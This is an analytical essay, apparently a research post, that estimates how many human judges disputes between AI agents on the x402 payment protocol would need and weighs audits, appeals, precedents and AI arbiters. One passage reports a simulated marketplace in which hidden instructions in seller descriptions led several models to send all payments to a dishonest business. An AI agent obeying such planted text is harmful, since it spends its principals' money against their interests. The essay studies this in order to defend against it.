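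Vaughn (2026), in *Half of x402’s Transaction Volume Is Artificial*, gives the headline count as 75 million payments worth $24 million in 30 days, or about 32 cents each. The staffing calculation is then:

- If 1.5% of the payments lead to a dispute, there are 1.125 million disputes a month.
- At ten minutes each, they take 187,500 hours.
- If a full-time judge hears cases for 140 hours a month, that is about 1,340 judges.
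- At $30 an hour, each ruling costs $5, almost 16 times the average payment.

The marketplace would spend $5.6 million a month to settle disputes worth a total of $360,000. At a dispute rate of 0.2%, about 180 judges would need 25,000 hours to settle 150,000 disputes, and each ruling would still cost $5.

Both rates come from bets. People challenge about 1.5% of the answers proposed to UMA, and about 0.2% of Polymarket's bets reach a vote. Nobody seems to have published a dispute rate for agents' purchases. That rate could be lower, since a 32-cent loss is rarely worth pursuing, or much higher if objecting is free. Buyers in the simulated Diagon market kept whatever they withheld, and they underpaid in 42% of deals. The ten-minute figure is also a guess. Ten minutes might be enough for the $40 dataset, but not for a file of two million records.

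### How much of the trade is real?

The 75 million figure doesn't fit other counts. The busiest week of 2026 up to late August had 8.7 million transfers worth $367,950, according to Cryptopolitan (2026). Thirty days at that pace would produce only 37 million. The record week, with 20.1 million transfers, was in November 2025, so the 75 million figure may include old data or be based on a different way of counting payments.

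Many of the payments aren't trade. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the analytics firm Artemis classified 64% of x402 transactions from November 2025 to February 2026 as "gamed", its term for suspected wash trading, in which people pay themselves to make a market look busy. Vaughn estimates that about half is artificial, but also that real volume is about $28,000 a day, which is only 3.5% of $24 million spread over 30 days. The two estimates therefore can't both describe the same money. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) concludes that the number of payments reflects how easy they are to manufacture rather than how widely people use the protocol.

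*The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), from the blockchain data company Bitquery, gives a more useful count. It found 18.3 million x402 payments on five blockchains in August 2026. Most of the money passed through a service that moves funds between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. Two repeating loops produced 83% of the agent-sized payments. In one, a single wallet paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days. Without the loops, about 2.2 million payments a month remain. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* gives a similar adjusted figure of 2.89 million for May.

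Not all of those buyers are AI agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) excluded payments that looked like self-dealing or came from very few buyers, which made up about half of the money. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of the rest seemed to come from agents rather than simple scripts. The test may be too strict, because it counts an agent that keeps buying one service at one price as a script.

Bitquery also measured how often payments were refunded, which is similar to a complaint rate. In August, a merchant escrow on the Base blockchain released about 168,000 payments, averaging roughly $41, and refunded 70 of them, or 0.04%. The table shows how many judges each combination would need.

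| Share of payments disputed | 75 million payments a month | 2.2 million payments a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1,340 judges | 39 judges |
| 0.2% | 180 judges | 5 judges |
| 0.04% | 36 judges | 1 judge |

A small team could probably handle today's disputes, unless complaining became free. At Diagon's 42% dispute rate, even 2.2 million payments would need 1,100 judges. Enough growth in trade would also create more disputes than a small team could handle. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. That total probably includes artificial payments too, but real trade could grow a hundredfold. The 1.125 million disputes in the first example are therefore a reasonable test for ways to resolve more disputes with the same amount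 of human time.

### Which cases are worth a person's time?

Undisputed payments don't have to wait for a judge, so Abba Baba, the escrow company that lets an AI model decide most disputes, exaggerates when it argues that a human review queue would limit the speed of all commerce between agents. But some rule has to keep most of the 32-cent complaints from reaching the judges.

The simplest rule is a minimum claim value. If human judges heard only claims above $50, a ruling would cost at most a tenth of the sum in dispute. More than 87% of the payments Chainalysis counted were below 10 cents, so this rule would remove nearly every case from the queue. The losses in those cases would remain, and a seller could stay below the minimum by splitting a $100 job into twenty $5 jobs. The minimum should therefore apply to the combined value of all complaints against a seller.

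Abba Baba's penalties have a similar gap. A seller whose reputation score has fallen below zero can still take jobs of up to $10, so it could keep cheating buyers of small sums indefinitely.

Automatic refunds are another way to avoid hearings. Refunding all 1.125 million disputed payments would cost $360,000, compared with $5.6 million for judging them. However, if refunds were always granted, buyers' agents would have an incentive to request them dishonestly. Under a quota that let each buyer automatically reclaim up to 1% of what it had already spent, a dishonest buyer could gain at most a 1% discount. Honest buyers whose complaints exceeded the quota would need a ruling on the rest.

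The marketplace could also let AI arbiters decide first and send the doubtful cases to people. Kota's tests of three models on prediction-market questions give the only rates available, and real disputes are probably harder. Applied to 1.125 million disputes, they produce these results:

| Cases the AI models settle | Errors by the models | Cases left for people | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
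| None | None | 1,125,000 | 1,340 |
| All three agree with high confidence (47% of cases, 97.87% right) | 11,300 | 596,250 | 710 |
| All three agree (82% of cases, 88.34% right) | 108,000 | 199,000 | 240 |

The cautious rule only halves the number of judges. Compared with the looser rule, it prevents about 97,000 errors but takes an extra 66,000 hours of human work. That work costs about $2 million, or about $20 per prevented error, to protect a payment of 32 cents each time.

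A better rule would also consider how much a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the AI's ruling is wrong, h the chance that a person's would be, L the loss from a wrong ruling and c the cost of a human ruling. A human ruling is worth its cost if:

(p − h)L > c

Suppose human judges never make mistakes and c, the cost of a human review, is $5. When the models confidently agree, they are wrong about 2% of the time, so only cases worth more than $235 should go to a person. When they agree with less confidence, the threshold is about $20, and when they disagree, it is about $12. The dispute over the $40 dataset would therefore go to a human judge unless the models confidently agreed.

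But people make mistakes. If they got 10% of cases wrong, the two lower thresholds would rise to about $34 and $16. In the confident cases, the models err less often than that, so using a human judge would lead to more wrong decisions at any price. L may also be much larger than the payment, for example if a finding of fraud would go on the loser's record.

### One ruling for many cases

Chargeback rules assume one clear order to argue about, as Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* points out, while agents may buy thousands of times an hour. This makes individual hearings impractical but also means many disputes will be alike. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a running count of agent payments, finds that 446 addresses make 87% of the payments it reads. Selling is concentrated too. Of the 80,642 sellers Bitquery found on Base in July, only 95 received 1,000 payments or more.

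Suppose software sorts the 1.125 million disputes into 2,250 groups of 500, with the same seller and the same fault within each group. Sixteen judges could handle them all, spending an hour on each group. Each group would cost $30, or 6 cents per dispute, and the judge would have six times as long to think about what "usable" means.

The drawback is that the software makes part of the decision when it forms the groups. For example, 500 buyers might complain about a missing comments column, when 40 of them had told the seller they didn't want it. The judge could read 20 random cases from each group before ruling. That would give an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 40, and the judge could then have the software separate those cases from the rest.

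Human judges can resolve more disputes if their rulings are binding on later cases. If a judge spends two hours on a question and the answer settles 10,000 later disputes, the cost is 0.6 cents per dispute. Some of those disputes won't arise, because both agents can look up the likely result and settle.

Somebody still has to decide whether a new case matches the old one, and AI models may do this inconsistently. When Kota's panel answered several questions from the same market using the same evidence, it got some right and others wrong in about 14% of the markets. A mistaken precedent would also produce the same error 10,000 times. The marketplace could limit these errors by making each precedent expire after six months unless a person renewed it.

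### Appeals that pay for themselves

If the loser of an AI ruling can buy a human hearing for $5, the fees pay for the judges, however many cases there are. Nobody would pay $5 to recover 32 cents. Someone who had lost $40 would have reason to appeal, even with no refund of the fee, if their chance of winning was above 12.5%.

The number of appeals is hard to predict. If losers appealed as rarely as they do over .uk domain names (about 1.7% of decisions), there would be about 19,000 appeals a month, which would require 23 judges. At eBay's rate of about 20%, there would be 225,000 a month, which would require 268 judges, though a $5 fee would probably keep the rate well below 20%.

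Paid appeals favour large sellers if rulings become precedents. A seller with a million similar sales might spend $5, or even $5,000, to reverse a ruling over 32 cents, while the buyer has no reason to spend anything. Over time, judges would mostly review rulings that sellers disliked, and the precedents would increasingly favour sellers. The marketplace could offset this by paying for some appeals on behalf of buyers, chosen at random or by how many other purchases the ruling affects.

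### Random audits

All the methods above depend on somebody complaining. In a random audit, a person checks a few deliveries whether or not anyone has complained, and the penalty for being caught deters sellers from cheating on the rest.

Let g be what a seller gains by cheating once, F the penalty and q the chance of an audit. A seller that cheats keeps g if nobody audits the sale. If somebody does, the seller has to return g and pay F. Cheating doesn't pay on average if:

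(1 − q)g − qF ≤ 0

This rearranges to q(F + g) ≥ g. With a gain of 30 cents and a penalty of $30, q has to be at least 0.30/30.30, so auditing 1% of sales is enough.

Auditing 1% of all payments would mean 750,000 audits a month if there were 75 million payments, which would take about 890 judges. For 2.2 million payments, it would mean 22,000 audits and take 26 judges. A penalty of $300 would reduce the necessary rate to 0.1%, and the number of judges to 89 for the larger volume and 3 for the smaller. Auditing 1% of the 1.125 million disputes would take only 13 judges. That might deter people from lying in disputes, but it wouldn't deter sellers whose buyers never complain.

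The inequality also assumes that the marketplace can collect the penalty. A seller with an empty wallet can abandon its account and open another. If it loses only the 5 cents it cost to set up the account, the marketplace would have to audit 86% of sales. ASPERN has read nearly 1.7 million agent registrations, which suggests that new identities are easy to create. The threat of a bad reputation won't help much either, since fewer than 6% of the sellers that Bitquery found on Base in July took any payment in August.

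A $30 bond solves the problem only if audits are quick. The busiest wallet in Bitquery's data makes three purchases a second. A dishonest seller with such a customer could make another 1,800 sales during a ten-minute audit and take $540, 18 times its bond. To prevent this, the escrow would have to hold the seller's earnings until the audit finished, or the bond would have to grow with the seller's sales.

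Auditors make mistakes as well. If they recognise only half of the cheating they examine, the audit rate has to double to 2%. If they wrongly penalise 5% of the honest sales they check, a 1% audit rate and a $30 penalty cost an honest seller 1.5 cents per sale on average, or 5% of a 30-cent price. A $300 penalty with a 0.1% audit rate has the same average cost, but concentrates it on fewer sellers. A penalty won't deter an agent that delivers bad data because it can't do any better, though it might persuade the owner to switch the agent off.

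### Losses that nobody reports

The escrow's 0.04% refund rate could mean that nearly every buyer was satisfied, that nobody checked, or that the buyers' software had no way to ask for a refund. In the BazaarBench simulation, 15.4% of deals were faulty although both agents had confirmed them. At that rate, 2.2 million payments a month would include about 340,000 faulty deals, while a 0.04% refund rate would produce only 880 refunds.

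An audit could show which is closer to the truth. Measuring a fault rate takes far less work than deterring faults. A random sample of 1,000 deliveries would measure a rate of around 15% to within about two percentage points, however large the market. One person spending ten minutes on each delivery could check the sample in about five weeks.

People may also fail to notice that their agent struck a poor bargain. Anthropic tested this in Project Deal by secretly varying the agents. In the real market, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for research, and in two of them each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

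On average, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, in markets where the average price was about $20. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as neutral, Opus's deals scored 4.05 and Haiku's scored 4.06.

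Those averages are weaker evidence than they look, because they would still be about 4 if some deals seemed unfair to buyers and others equally unfair to sellers. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results across markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, but the sample is too small to rule out that many noticed a difference. The participants also never exchanged goods on Haiku's terms. Someone who had handed over the bike for $38 might have thought harder about the price.

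Still, a person who sees only one deal can't know what a better agent would have achieved. Even if they found out, they would usually have no legal claim. The buyer of the bike broke no promise, and contract law doesn't normally let people undo a deal just because they got a bad price. Even a perfect court with unlimited judges would not compensate them for this loss.

Agents can also lose money by choosing badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led by Microsoft, simulated markets where customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors. Each agent had to find the cheapest business that offered everything its customer wanted. All the models favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Businesses that replied first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

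Taking the first offer does no harm if it is as good as the others, but most models also did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. A customer whose agent never looked at the cheaper restaurant would have no grounds for a dispute, because the restaurant the agent chose did nothing wrong.

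Other losses in the experiment did involve wrongdoing. Some businesses invented awards or reviews, and others hid instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. The customers would have had a good case, but they had no reason to suspect anything. An auditor could look for such cases by giving the same request to a different agent and checking whether it chose the same business. A program could do most of this checking cheaply and refer only the suspicious businesses to a person.

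### When agents file too many claims

Agents could also file far more claims than people do. If an agent can write a claim for half a cent and a person needs ten minutes to read it, someone with $1,000 could file 200,000 claims and occupy 238 judges for a month. The claims wouldn't have to succeed, because a long enough queue would make judges miss their deadlines. A dishonest buyer would profit from that if a missed deadline means a refund, as under *ERC-8183*, and a dishonest seller would have the same incentive if the seller wins by default.

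A few addresses already post feedback in bulk. ASPERN reports that ten addresses wrote 38% of the roughly 818,000 agent ratings in its data. Although a rating is not a claim, software that can post hundreds of thousands of ratings could probably file claims too.

A filing fee of $1 would cut the number of claims someone could file with $1,000 from 200,000 to fewer than 1,000, which one judge could decide in little more than a month. It would also shut out every honest claim for 32 cents. The marketplace could avoid this by charging one fee for a group of similar claims, so that a hundred buyers would pay a cent each. Refunding the fee to winners would also help honest claimants.

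Judges could also take one case from each principal in turn, so that others would not have to wait for all 200,000 of one company's claims to be decided. This works only if the marketplace can identify the principals. The 1.7 million registrations that ASPERN counted belong to about 1.4 million owners, but these owners are blockchain addresses, and one company can have thousands of them.

A sudden mass of claims can be genuine. If a seller has cheated 200,000 buyers, the claims reveal a hidden loss, and blocking them would protect the seller. Grouping the claims before anyone judges them is safer than rejecting them, because a person can check a sample to see whether the complaint is real.

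### Reviewers who approve everything

Human judges could handle more disputes if they spent less time on each. If they only reviewed AI rulings, at one minute each, the number of judges needed would fall from 1,340 to 134. CryptoSlate estimates that manually confirming a payment costs 3 to 10 cents at $25 an hour, which allows 4 to 14 seconds. That is enough time to click a button, but not to read a one-line description and open a file.

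*Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "span of control" from management, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. It says any system with human oversight has to establish how many agents an expert can watch without excessive fatigue or too many errors, but gives no number. That number will depend on the task, since checking whether a file is empty is less tiring than interpreting a contract.

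A reviewer's accuracy doesn't show whether they actually examined the cases. If the AI's rulings are right 97.87% of the time, a reviewer who approves all of them without reading will also be right 97.87% of the time, which may well be more often than a careful person judging every case alone.

The marketplace could test reviewers by taking rulings that several people had checked carefully, changing some so that the wrong side wins, and mixing them with real ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of the planted errors. At that rate, the reviewer would correct about 6 of the roughly 21 wrong rulings in every 1,000 real ones. At one minute per ruling, reviewing all 1,000 costs $500, or about $78 per corrected error. This could be worthwhile for disputes over thousands of dollars, but for 32-cent payments it would be cheaper to refund everyone who complained.
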